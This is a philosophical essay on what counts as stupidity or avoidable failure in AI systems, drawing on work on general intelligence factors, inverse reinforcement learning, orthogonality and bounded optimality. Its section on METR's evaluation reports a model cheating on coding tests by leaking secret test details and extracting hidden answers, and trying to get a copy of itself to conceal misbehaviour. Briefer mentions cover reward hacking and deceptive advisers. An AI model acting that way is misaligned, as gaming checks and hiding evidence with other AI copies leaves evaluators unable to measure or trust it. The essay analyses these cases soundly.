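Going back to a rejected rule resembles Lieber and colleagues' persistence in error. It may still be an incapacity, if the models could not keep track of the feedback over many turns. The researchers tried giving the models notes that restated the current guess at the rule and the feedback so far. The notes seemed to help in the hardest image condition, but the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so we cannot tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

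Another of their results fits misuse of an ability better. Four models worked on pattern puzzles written in text, each with eight answers to choose from. They scored higher with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The researchers think long chains of reasoning gave the wrong options more chance to confuse the models. Whatever the reason, the models could do better than they did in their usual mode, and with less computation.

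### The case against a single scale

So far we have assumed that a scale of intelligence exists and asked what lies at the bottom of it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any such scale is arbitrary. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. They point out that a system can do well with some goals and environments and poorly with others, and that there is no correct way to sort and weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give it a very different number.

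They use examples to argue against treating human abilities as the standard. People cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all of our plans would fail in the deep sea. Concluding that a self-driving car lacks intelligence because it fails in a chess tournament would be as unfair as a dolphin judging our intelligence by our echolocation. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and inabilities in patterns not found in people.

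Legg and Hutter's weights are meant to avoid human bias, but someone still has to choose the reference machine, and a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would presumably say that the weights are therefore still arbitrary.

If they are right, we can infer little about a system's overall intelligence from one absurd mistake. When a program mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, the error shows only that the program has a blind spot, and optical illusions show that people have those too. The error would place the program far below us if intelligence were a single scale. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a program has broad abilities.

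This is a good argument against inferring that a system is stupid because it made a stupid mistake. But if the goal is to sort photographs, the program has still failed at it, whatever else it can do, and we can ask whether it could have done better with the information and resources it had.

### The reply from the general factor

Arbitrary weights do not always lead to an arbitrary ranking. Suppose system A scores 80 on one test and 40 on another, B scores 60 on both, and C scores 30 and 20. The order of A and B depends on how we weight the tests, but C comes last under any weighting that counts both. If systems that did well on one test nearly always did well on the others, most pairs would be like A and C, and the choice of weights would hardly matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore strongest when abilities are weakly correlated.

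People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Researchers often measure the pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between those tested. This sum, called the first component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people.

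Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to language models released up to December 2025. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and science, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues tested 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for 75%. Correlations are lower in other samples. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation between tasks of 0.56 across 29 models.

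Part of Krakauer's 90% arises because newer models are better than old ones at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. When he removed a linear time trend, the figure fell to 77%, still well above the human range. Among models released from September 2024, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived, it was 64% on four benchmarks. Only four such models had the necessary results, so the drop may be due to chance.

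Krakauer thinks specialisation lies beneath the general factor. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the calculation itself would produce an average close to that, because the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally. What remains of each model's scores must therefore add up to roughly zero, so a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit on others. Five remainders that vary equally and add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4. Better evidence for specialisation is that some correlations stayed positive, such as those between competition mathematics and advanced science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

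A general factor can also exist without a single ability that causes good performance. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical *g*, which only summarises correlations between scores, from a causal one. Language models learn from overlapping text, and their developers work to raise scores on known benchmarks, so scores could rise together without a common ability causing this.

The reply's main limitation is that Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim is about every kind of intelligence, while the correlations hold among language models, mostly on tests that resemble examinations. Deep Fritz would beat every language model at chess but score nothing on these tests, and a digger wasp could not take them at all. A general factor among language models therefore gives us no way to rank a wasp against a chess program.

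Even for language models, the factor leaves out a good deal. In another of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes that must be empty. Eleven people worked from images with no record of their moves and averaged 0.878 out of 1 on the hard version. Their main difficulty was remembering. Several models had the full record and scored near zero. The models had trouble using information that was in front of them. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text to the image, although the text contained nothing new about the boxes.

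Some of the results, however, suggest that more capable models fail in more familiar ways. The models' combined scores on these psychological tests correlated strongly (0.86) with their averages on standard benchmarks. Two of the strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also had difficulty in roughly the same conditions as people, while the other eight did not. But ten models are too few to establish a trend, and all of them have since been superseded.

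### Which kinds of opposite remain

Incapacity is a true opposite of ability, provided that we specify the tasks. In Kolasani and colleagues' tests, some language models could hardly win a game of chess against a random opponent. Those models lacked the ability to play chess under the test's rules, and we can say so without a general scale. We can also call one system less able than another over a set of tasks if it does no better on any of them and worse on some. Many pairs of systems can't be compared this way, and for them "less intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone decides how much each task counts.

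Systematic error is an opposite in another sense, because its direction is reversed. The classifier with the swapped labels and the dual agent do the reverse of what we want, as skilfully as a system that does what we want. A skilled agent that pursues punishment can therefore do far worse than a random one. Since neither system lacks ability, the remedy is to reverse the classifier's answers or the agent's rewards. More training with the same swapped labels would only make the classifier wrong more often.

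Avoidable failure is not the opposite of intelligence in either sense, because it depends on the gap between what a system achieved and what it could have achieved. Suppose the best program for one computer would win 90 of 100 games against a certain opponent, but the program it actually runs wins 60. A weaker computer runs the best program its hardware can support, which also wins 60. A scale based on results ranks the two computers equally, but only the first has an avoidable shortfall, of 30 games, because its hardware could support better play.

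## Judging competence against a goal

The comparison between 60 wins and a possible 90 assumes that the program ought to win. If a program loses every game, its results fit both a hopeless player trying to win and a perfect player trying to lose. Its shortfall could hardly be larger if the goal is to win, but it has none if the goal is to lose.

### Losing on purpose

Chess programmers have built programs that try to lose. In *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*, Birchfield (2021) told an online forum about one called Badfish, a modified version of the strong chess program Stockfish. Another member, Uri Blass, thought its maker had done a bad job. He wrote that the best way to lose is to play well until the opponent has little left but two pawns, then use the surplus pieces to force the opponent to win.

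To show how, he posted a game in which Black was a program that moves at random. By move 34 White had captured everything except Black's king and two pawns. White then steered these towards its own king, giving up a knight, a rook and a queen, and on move 65 one of the pawns checkmated White.

Anyone who stopped watching at move 34 would have thought White was trying to win and playing well. Another forum member explained that, early in the game, a program built to lose should evaluate positions much as one built to win does, because both need a large advantage in material. It should not simply reverse every evaluation, as people often assume. He compared chess with Nim, in which players take turns to remove sticks from heaps. Taking the last stick wins in one version and loses in the other, but correct play is the same in both until only one heap has more than a single stick. Good moves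 can therefore mislead us about a player's goal as easily as bad results can.

This matters more when we depend on the system we are judging. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed training two kinds of chess adviser, one to help the player and one to make the player lose by giving deceptively bad advice. The player would not know which kind was advising. A player who lost a bishop by following a suggestion might call the adviser stupid, but if the adviser was hostile, it did its job well.

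### Many goals for one policy

Computer scientists meet the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from behaviour.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the case in which the observed behaviour is optimal. They identified degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that many different reward functions can make the same policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy then collects the same total reward, so every policy is optimal and this reward function fits whatever the agent does.

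One remedy is to choose the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies score the same. But multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, so there is no widest margin unless the rewards are capped. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add a cap and a penalty that favours giving rewards in few situations. Both are reasonable, but the person inferring the reward function has to choose them because the behaviour doesn't determine them.

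Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Watching the agent in more environments can remove much of the rest. Someone who always walks to work through a park may like the trees or may just be taking the shortest route, and we could find out by watching what she does after a shorter path opens along the main road. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if an agent mixes a certain type of randomness into its choices, we can recover its reward function up to a constant by knowing how it behaves in sufficiently different environments.

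This assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. If we applied the assumption to Kramnik, we would have to conclude that he wanted Fritz to checkmate him. Under this assumption nobody could be stupid, because we would treat every apparent failure as evidence of an unusual goal.

A milder assumption is that agents are "noisily rational", choosing each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Better actions are more likely, but any action is possible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this model fits people badly because human errors are often systematic. Under the model, a chess player who fell into the same opening trap every week would appear to prefer falling into it.

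### When the agent may be bad at getting what it wants

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what we can infer about an agent if we assume nothing about its rationality. They explain its behaviour using a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The pair is compatible with an observed policy π if the planner produces exactly that policy when given R, that is, if p(R) = π.

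Here are five compatible pairs for the program that always loses at chess:

| Planner | Reward function | Verdict on the play |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best move for its reward | Rewards losing | Flawless |
| Chooses the worst move for its reward | Rewards winning | As bad as possible |
| Makes these moves whatever its reward | Zero for everything | Nothing to fail at |
| Chooses the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move it in fact makes, 0 for any other | Flawless |
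| Tries to find good moves but has certain blind spots | Rewards winning | Bad, in ways we could list |

Such pairs are easy to find, because for any policy there is a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as Legg and Hutter did for environments, by the length of the shortest program. They argue that it does not help:

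1. Any compatible pair is a recipe for the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. No pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The planner that ignores its reward needs only the policy and a short instruction. The planner that collects 1 for whatever it does needs little more. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.
3. Every pair has an opposite, with the signs of both planner and reward function reversed. Reversing them takes one short instruction, so the opposite is about as simple as the original.
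4. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it includes information that the policy leaves out, such as how far each choice falls short of the best one.

They illustrate the last step with an experiment in which the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Calling this a bias isn't enough, because a full explanation also has to give the effect's size and account for why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

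The first three steps can be proved if the programming language is reasonable. A perverse language could give the sensible explanation the very short code "0". The fourth step is a conjecture, which the paper supports by describing how complicated human biases are and how often people disagree about them. But the third step alone means that simplicity can't settle whether the losing program is perfect or perfectly bad. The paper also shows that adding running time to the measure of complexity does not remove the problem.

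The two opposite explanations may describe the same machine. A program that looks for the highest score, with +1 for a loss, does the same calculation as one that looks for the lowest score, with +1 for a win, except that the signs are reversed. This is a good reason not to puzzle over which is "really" happening inside the program. But since "perfect" and "as bad as possible" can both describe the same machine, we need something besides its behaviour to choose between them.

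The same ambiguity limits what a helper can guarantee. A helper's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. Even a very clever helper therefore cannot rule out serving our goals very badly if it knows nothing about them.

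### Evidence beyond the moves

People judge one another's competence all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them.

People don't fully agree on how to explain behaviour or on what counts as rational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The paradox is a set of choices between gambles in which common preferences break a rule of standard decision theory. Whether someone judges an action stupid therefore depends on the person judging as well as on the agent.

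Once we make such assumptions, other evidence becomes useful. One forum member suggested resigning on the first move as a way to lose at chess, which suggests a test. If we give the losing program a resign button, a bad player that is trying to win has no reason to press it, while a player that is trying to lose should press it at once. The test can distinguish these two only because we have already ruled out a planner that wants to win but always chooses the worst action, since it would press the button too.

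Repeated tests can also correct a wrong guess about a goal, because a guess that fitted the first task by accident is likely to fail in a later one. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an agent that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the agent surprises the person by acting worse than the person would have, the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The agent tries to keep the number of surprises low.

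A goal is also worth attributing if it helps us predict what a system will do in new situations. We can predict a good deal about Deep Fritz by assuming that it is trying to give checkmate, but the same assumption doesn't help us predict what a program that moves at random will do. Saying that Fritz has no goal and merely has a planner that searches for checkmate would only move the goal to another part of the description.

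Sometimes rival goals predict the same actions, and then we need to know how the system came about. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple agent that starts by repeatedly pressing the first of two buttons, and switches to the other whenever an outside observer presses a third button, marked X. The agent's goal may be to press the first button, in which case X disrupts it, or to press whichever button the observer has selected. Both goals fit everything it does. The agent is working properly throughout if an engineer installed X as a selector switch, but is failing half of the time if X is a loose wire.

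We can usually tell what a chess program's goal is from its design history. A member of the forum where Birchfield posted recalled Andworst, a version of the chess program Andscacs whose author had reversed its evaluation so that it would always play the worst move. Its calculations are equally consistent with a goal of losing and with a goal of winning pursued badly, but we know that its author meant it to play badly.

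History is less helpful for people and animals, because they have no designer whose intentions we could look up. Some researchers hope to explain human biases as good uses of limited brainpower in our ancestors' environments. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and object that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. History can also mislead us about AI systems, because a trained system may pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

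We can also look for evidence of an optimiser's goal in how it chooses its actions. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker and has a hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, but she stays in. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that Bob probably lacks the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him with a big win, and has judged from his manner that he has them. Both explanations fit her action, but if Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimated its chance of winning from the cards and stayed in when the chance was high, or estimated it from Bob's behaviour and stayed in when the chance was low.

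This works only if the parts of the program represent what they seem to represent. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else, and neither a human brain nor a neural network has labelled variables.

### One model, three scores

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, shows how far a score can depend on the goal. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and recorded how reliably the model completed each one. METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* adds that the measure doesn't show how long the model itself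 can keep running.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same basic software set-up.

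The treatment of these runs matters a great deal. Suppose that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard the four runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same thing happened to Sol's time horizon:

- With cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
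- With those runs discarded, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- With cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours.

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The result depends heavily on which runs the testers identify as cheating and how they treat those runs. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. The highest figure, 270 hours, is far longer than any task in the set takes a person, and METR says it is well beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results.

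Even the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is an imperfect measure of ability. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the rule can understate what the model can do. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success, which overstates it. METR also thinks the amount of cheating can depend on the wording of its prompts and task instructions. If so, rewording them could change the score without any change in the model's ability.

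The lowest and highest estimates in effect assess the model against different goals. A successful cheat is a failure if the goal is to solve the tasks within the rules, but a success, and sometimes a skilful one, if the goal is to get a pass mark. Discarding the runs with cheats avoids choosing between the goals but loses evidence of the model's competence at both.

The scores do not show whether Sol misunderstood the rules or understood them and broke them anyway. METR, which had access to Sol's written reasoning, reports that Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of Sol, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment is some evidence against misunderstanding, because a system that thinks a shortcut is allowed has little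 reason to hide it. But those incidents happened outside METR's tests, so they do not establish why Sol cheated in any particular case.

Good behaviour would leave a similar doubt. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these tendencies, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication, although METR says their review did not change any of its conclusions.

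### A brilliant machine with an absurd goal

The gap between skill and goal is much wider in some thought experiments. In one, which the psychologist Gary Marcus described in the *New Yorker* in 2012, an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Some people would say the computer is too stupid to understand a simple instruction, while others would say it is extremely intelligent and something else has gone wrong.

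Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, thinks the story contradicts itself. Most of us would think a person insane if they suggested forcibly rewiring everyone's brains to make them happy. He argues that a machine able to overpower humanity would need an excellent understanding of people, so it could hardly be confused enough to think that benevolence required this. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view in *Enlightenment Now*.

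Loosemore also quotes an earlier exchange between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine whose designers trained it to recognise smiling faces so that it would value happiness. The machine then filled the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

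The usual reply is that the machine need not have misunderstood anything. It may know that its designers would hate the drip, but it chooses its actions to maximise the quantity specified in its program. If this quantity measures only pleasure, knowing what the designers intended helps the machine predict that they will resist, but gives it no reason to do what they intended. As Yudkowsky put it, people who expect otherwise imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the code and decides to correct the programmer's mistakes.

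How well Hibbard's objection applies depends on how the machine stores its goal. Suppose the goal is a sentence, "make people happy", which the machine interprets using everything it knows. A machine that read this as an order to attach people to drips would have misunderstood something, and we could reasonably doubt its understanding of other things, as Loosemore suggests. Now suppose the goal is a fixed detector that gives a high score to anything resembling a smile. The machine may have an excellent concept of happiness elsewhere in its memory, but that concept does not affect the score. The objection applies much better to the first machine than to the second.

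Loosemore also argues that, however the goal is stored, a capable reasoner would know that its concepts have vague boundaries, that new information can overturn old conclusions, and that it often has to stop reasoning early for lack of time. If its designers protested that a conclusion was obviously wrong, it should treat this as evidence that it had made a mistake. He thinks the disaster stories rest on an unstated assumption that the machine can never doubt its conclusions, and he denies that such a machine deserves to be called intelligent. This is close to Lieber and colleagues' view of stupidity as persistence in error.

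The argument is strong when applied to factual beliefs. A machine that believed people enjoyed the drip should reconsider when they screamed. But if the machine is trying only to maximise a chemical measure of pleasure, and the drip does maximise it, the protests show that its goal differs from what the designers wanted, which it may already know, rather than that it has miscalculated.

Loosemore answers that designers can give the machine a rule to check with them before it acts. Yudkowsky agreed this was a good idea, but worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might rewire their brains instead. Loosemore asks why it would not check with them before rewiring them. This is a good reply if the rule is to ask permission for every action, but it fails if the rule is to maximise the programmers' approval, since rewiring them would achieve that.

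The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to about what is possible. Loosemore is right that a builder need not make a machine with one rigid goal and no checks, but greater intelligence will not add the checks for us, as his opponents rightly say. Designers also cannot wait until the machine understands them and then rely on it to do what they meant, because they have to give it that aim beforehand, when it may not understand them very well.

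### Whether intelligence should improve the goal

A related dispute concerns goals that are absurd even though the machine serves exactly what its designers specified. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for fearing such machines uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
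2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated as a claim about what is possible in principle. Müller and Cannon think it is true of *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal. But they say the first premise is about *general intelligence*, the wide range of abilities that people have, at a higher level. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing and sometimes change them, so a machine that surpassed us in general intelligence should be able to do this too.

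Müller and Cannon think the first premise becomes doubtful if we use the instrumental sense throughout. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it has no knowledge of the world outside the game, and it is unclear how getting better at Go would give it any. They imagine a superintelligent Go program that realises it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, and ask why it would think of that but never realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. They cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who uses the term "singularity paradox" for the general puzzle of people fearing machines that are superintelligent but "too dumb to possess common sense".

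Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the instrumental sense is enough for both premises, because every part of intelligence serves some goal. The Go program could consider whether keeping promises is better. But if "better" means "wins more games", keeping a promise that doesn't affect the game is not better, and the program would be right to reject the idea. Greater intelligence makes some thoughts harder to accept because they are false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

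He applies the same reasoning to a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it does not switch. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see beyond this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips and must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal".

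He allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI reads the machine's code and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the machine agrees, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Changing its goal would then produce more paperclips than keeping it, so the machine changes it.

Häggström's argument is convincing for a machine that judges everything by one final goal. It is less convincing for other agents, which may include people. Müller and Cannon point out that we often reflect on our goals when two of them conflict. This partly supports Häggström, because we are then judging one goal by others we already have. But someone with many loosely connected goals could change a great deal through this process, and Häggström himself doubts whether people have final goals at all. Whether an advanced AI would keep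 an absurd goal may therefore depend on whether its goals form one fixed ranking or a loose collection that it has to reconcile.

Moral realists, who think some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants, have another reply. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and that a truly rational one would pursue pleasure. It gives the thesis a probability of about 50%. Häggström also takes moral realism seriously and thinks it leaves some questions about the risk argument open.

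But the argument requires both that a machine could discover moral facts and that discovering them would change what it does. A machine might accept that paperclips are worthless by an objective moral standard and go on making them, just as the machine with the drip might know what its designers meant and ignore it. Calling the paperclip maker irrational for that reason would assume that rationality includes caring about moral facts as well as knowing them.

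### Three faults that look alike

These disputes conflate three faults. A machine can fail at its own goal, pursue a goal its designer did not intend, or have a goal that is not worth having. Observers may call any of these stupid, but not all of them count as stupidity under the theories of stupidity and intelligence.

The least controversial case of stupidity is failing at one's own goal. A paperclip machine that melted down its own tools to make a few more clips, and could then make no more, would be doing badly by its only standard. Legg and Hutter's measure would give it a low intelligence score if it often failed like this in many environments. Golob defines stupidity relative to the agent's own goal, and would call the failure stupid if the machine had concepts but lacked one better suited to the job. Häggström could call the machine unintelligent without criticising its goal.

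In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Armstrong and Mindermann mention, a learning program exploited a bug to score highly by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. If its goal was the score, it did very well, so neither Golob nor Häggström would have grounds to call it stupid. Loosemore would probably call a much more advanced machine stupid if it could understand what its designers wanted but still behaved this way and ignored their objections. Those who distinguish understanding an intention from adopting it would not call that machine stupid.

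A perfectly efficient paperclip machine whose designer wanted only paperclips has neither of these faults. Müller and Cannon might still say that it lacks general intelligence if it cannot question its goal, and a moral realist who thinks that rational agents pursue what is good would call it irrational. On Häggström's view, both criticisms are wrong. Nor is the machine stupid by Golob's definition, because its concepts serve its goal well.

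Whether an optimiser fails avoidably depends on which goal we judge it against. The boat may fall little or not at all short when judged by its score, but far short when judged by the goal of finishing the race. The paperclip machine fails by a moral standard only if we include that standard in the goal. The boat's designers wanted a program that would race properly but chose a reward that served this goal badly, so they failed even if the program did not. Whether they could have avoided this depends on how much time they had for testing and how hard the bug was to find.

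## Judging competence against resources and circumstances

To judge the boat's designers fairly, we have to allow for their limited time, just as we have to allow for the limited memory and information of a program or a wasp. But we can allow for too much, because almost any failure looks unavoidable once we list enough limits. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists have tried to work out how much allowance to make.

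### From the best choice to the best program

Traditional economics assumed an "economic man" who knows his options, ranks every outcome consistently and can calculate which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people do such calculations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a standard of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms really have, and later called this *bounded rationality*.

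One of Simon's simplifications is to look for an outcome that is good enough. Someone selling a house may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. This makes sense if offers arrive one at a time and she has to answer each before she hears the next. A chess player can similarly stop searching after finding a move that leads to a clearly won position. Simon roughly estimated that the next eight moves by each side in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. In two positions he tried, this method required examining fewer than 100.

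The player can't be blamed for not examining the rest, because her brain is limited, but she may still have examined the wrong 100. Simon accepted that organisms may not use the best short cuts, even among those simple enough for them. To say how much worse a short cut is than the best one, we need to know what the best one would achieve.

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that a rational agent should take into account the time and effort that thinking requires. He defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A player with one minute for a move would then examine the lines that lead to the best move she can find in that time. Russell and Subramanian objected in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that choosing those lines is itself a calculation, which uses up some of the minute and is often harder than the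 original problem.

Their solution was to compare whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine could run would do better on average:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

where:

- M is the machine, with its particular speed and memory;
- L_M is the set of programs that M can run;
- E is a set of environments, with a probability for each;
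- V(l, M, E) is the average value that program l achieves on M in those environments, by a utility function that defines the designer's problem;
- argmax picks out the program with the highest value.

A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would choose perfect moves given unlimited time. In a tournament it would lose on time, because it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, according to Russell and Subramanian. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits, can hold at most 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. Only a small share of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules. The machine can therefore always meet the standard, even if nobody knows which program would do it.

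Russell and Subramanian also worked out bounded-optimal programs for a simpler task. They simulated a machine that reads the addresses on letters and has to deal with each letter before the next one arrives. When the deadline is fixed in advance, the best program is the single most accurate recognition procedure that finishes in time. When letters arrive irregularly, it can be better to run several procedures in turn, from fast and crude to slow and accurate, and act on the best answer so far when the next letter comes. At about six letters a minute, the best series outperformed the best single procedure by about 7%. Both used the same hardware, so the difference came from the choice of program.

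The cognitive scientists Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply the idea to people in *Resource-rational analysis*. They call a mental shortcut resource-rational if it gives the highest expected utility of any the brain can carry out, after subtracting the expected value of the time and mental effort it uses. Suppose someone choosing among seven gambles wants to win at least $5. If the second gamble she looks at always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the other five, and the time she saves may be worth more than a slightly better gamble.

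Good's difficulty seems to apply here too, because finding the best short cut could take more effort than any short cut saves. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people rarely have to find it themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the searching. They do not expect the resulting short cuts to be perfect, since these processes also have limited information. For instance, when people in experiments judge which way most of a group of dots is moving, they gather more evidence before answering than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

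Lieder and Griffiths offer this as a method for modelling the mind and say that it is not a new standard for judging people. If people do worse than the model predicts, the researcher may revise the assumed limits of the brain and try again. That is ordinary practice when the aim is to discover those limits. But if we judged someone's competence this way, we could excuse any mistake by supposing a limit that made it unavoidable, so a limit counts as an excuse only if we have evidence for it apart from the mistake itself.

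### The avoidable shortfall

Bounded optimality is a yes-or-no standard, but we can turn it into a measure by subtracting what a program achieves from what the best program for its machine would achieve:

avoidable shortfall of l = V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E)

This is a working formula for this discussion, not an established measure, though Russell and Subramanian prove a result about the same difference. They show that when a program is assembled from learned procedures, its shortfall is, with high probability, at most the error in learning the procedures plus twice the error in estimating how good they are. If the first error is 2 points and the second is 1, this bound puts the program at most 4 points short of the best.

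For an example, suppose that a machine has to solve problems, half of which come with plenty of time and half with a tight deadline. It could run three programs:

| Program | Score with plenty of time | Score with a tight deadline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Quick rule | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Check the deadline, then choose between the other two | 100 | 80 | 90 |

If the machine has enough memory for the third program, the quick rule has an avoidable shortfall of 10. If the third program does not fit, the quick rule is the best one available and its avoidable shortfall is 0. Its answers are the same in both cases, so we cannot work out the shortfall from the answers alone.

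We also can't work it out from a single problem. Suppose the third program does not fit, and the quick rule scores 80 on a problem for which there was plenty of time. Exact search would have scored 100, but a machine that ran it to gain those 20 points would lose 80 on every problem with a tight deadline. Conversely, exact search gives a perfect answer whenever it has time, yet always using it scores 30 points less on average than always using the quick rule.

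We should therefore judge a policy before judging the single acts it produces. An act is an avoidable failure if a better policy was available and would have done better on that occasion. So it can be unfair to quote a program's most absurd answer as proof of bad design, because the best available policy may have to answer a few rare questions absurdly in order to answer common ones well.

The set of environments, E, has to reflect what the system could have known. For any computer with a little memory, there is a program that prints next week's winning lottery numbers. If E contained only next week's draw, that program would be the best, and anyone who picked other numbers would have an avoidable shortfall. E therefore has to include every draw that the player could not have ruled out beforehand, each with its probability. In a fair lottery, all choices of numbers then have the same chance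 of winning, so it is not stupid to pick numbers that lose.

### Whether a fixed program could have done otherwise

A common objection is that a program's failures are never avoidable. Apart from random numbers and accidents of timing, a program given the same inputs in the same state does the same thing every time. On this view, it did the best it could because it could not have done anything else.

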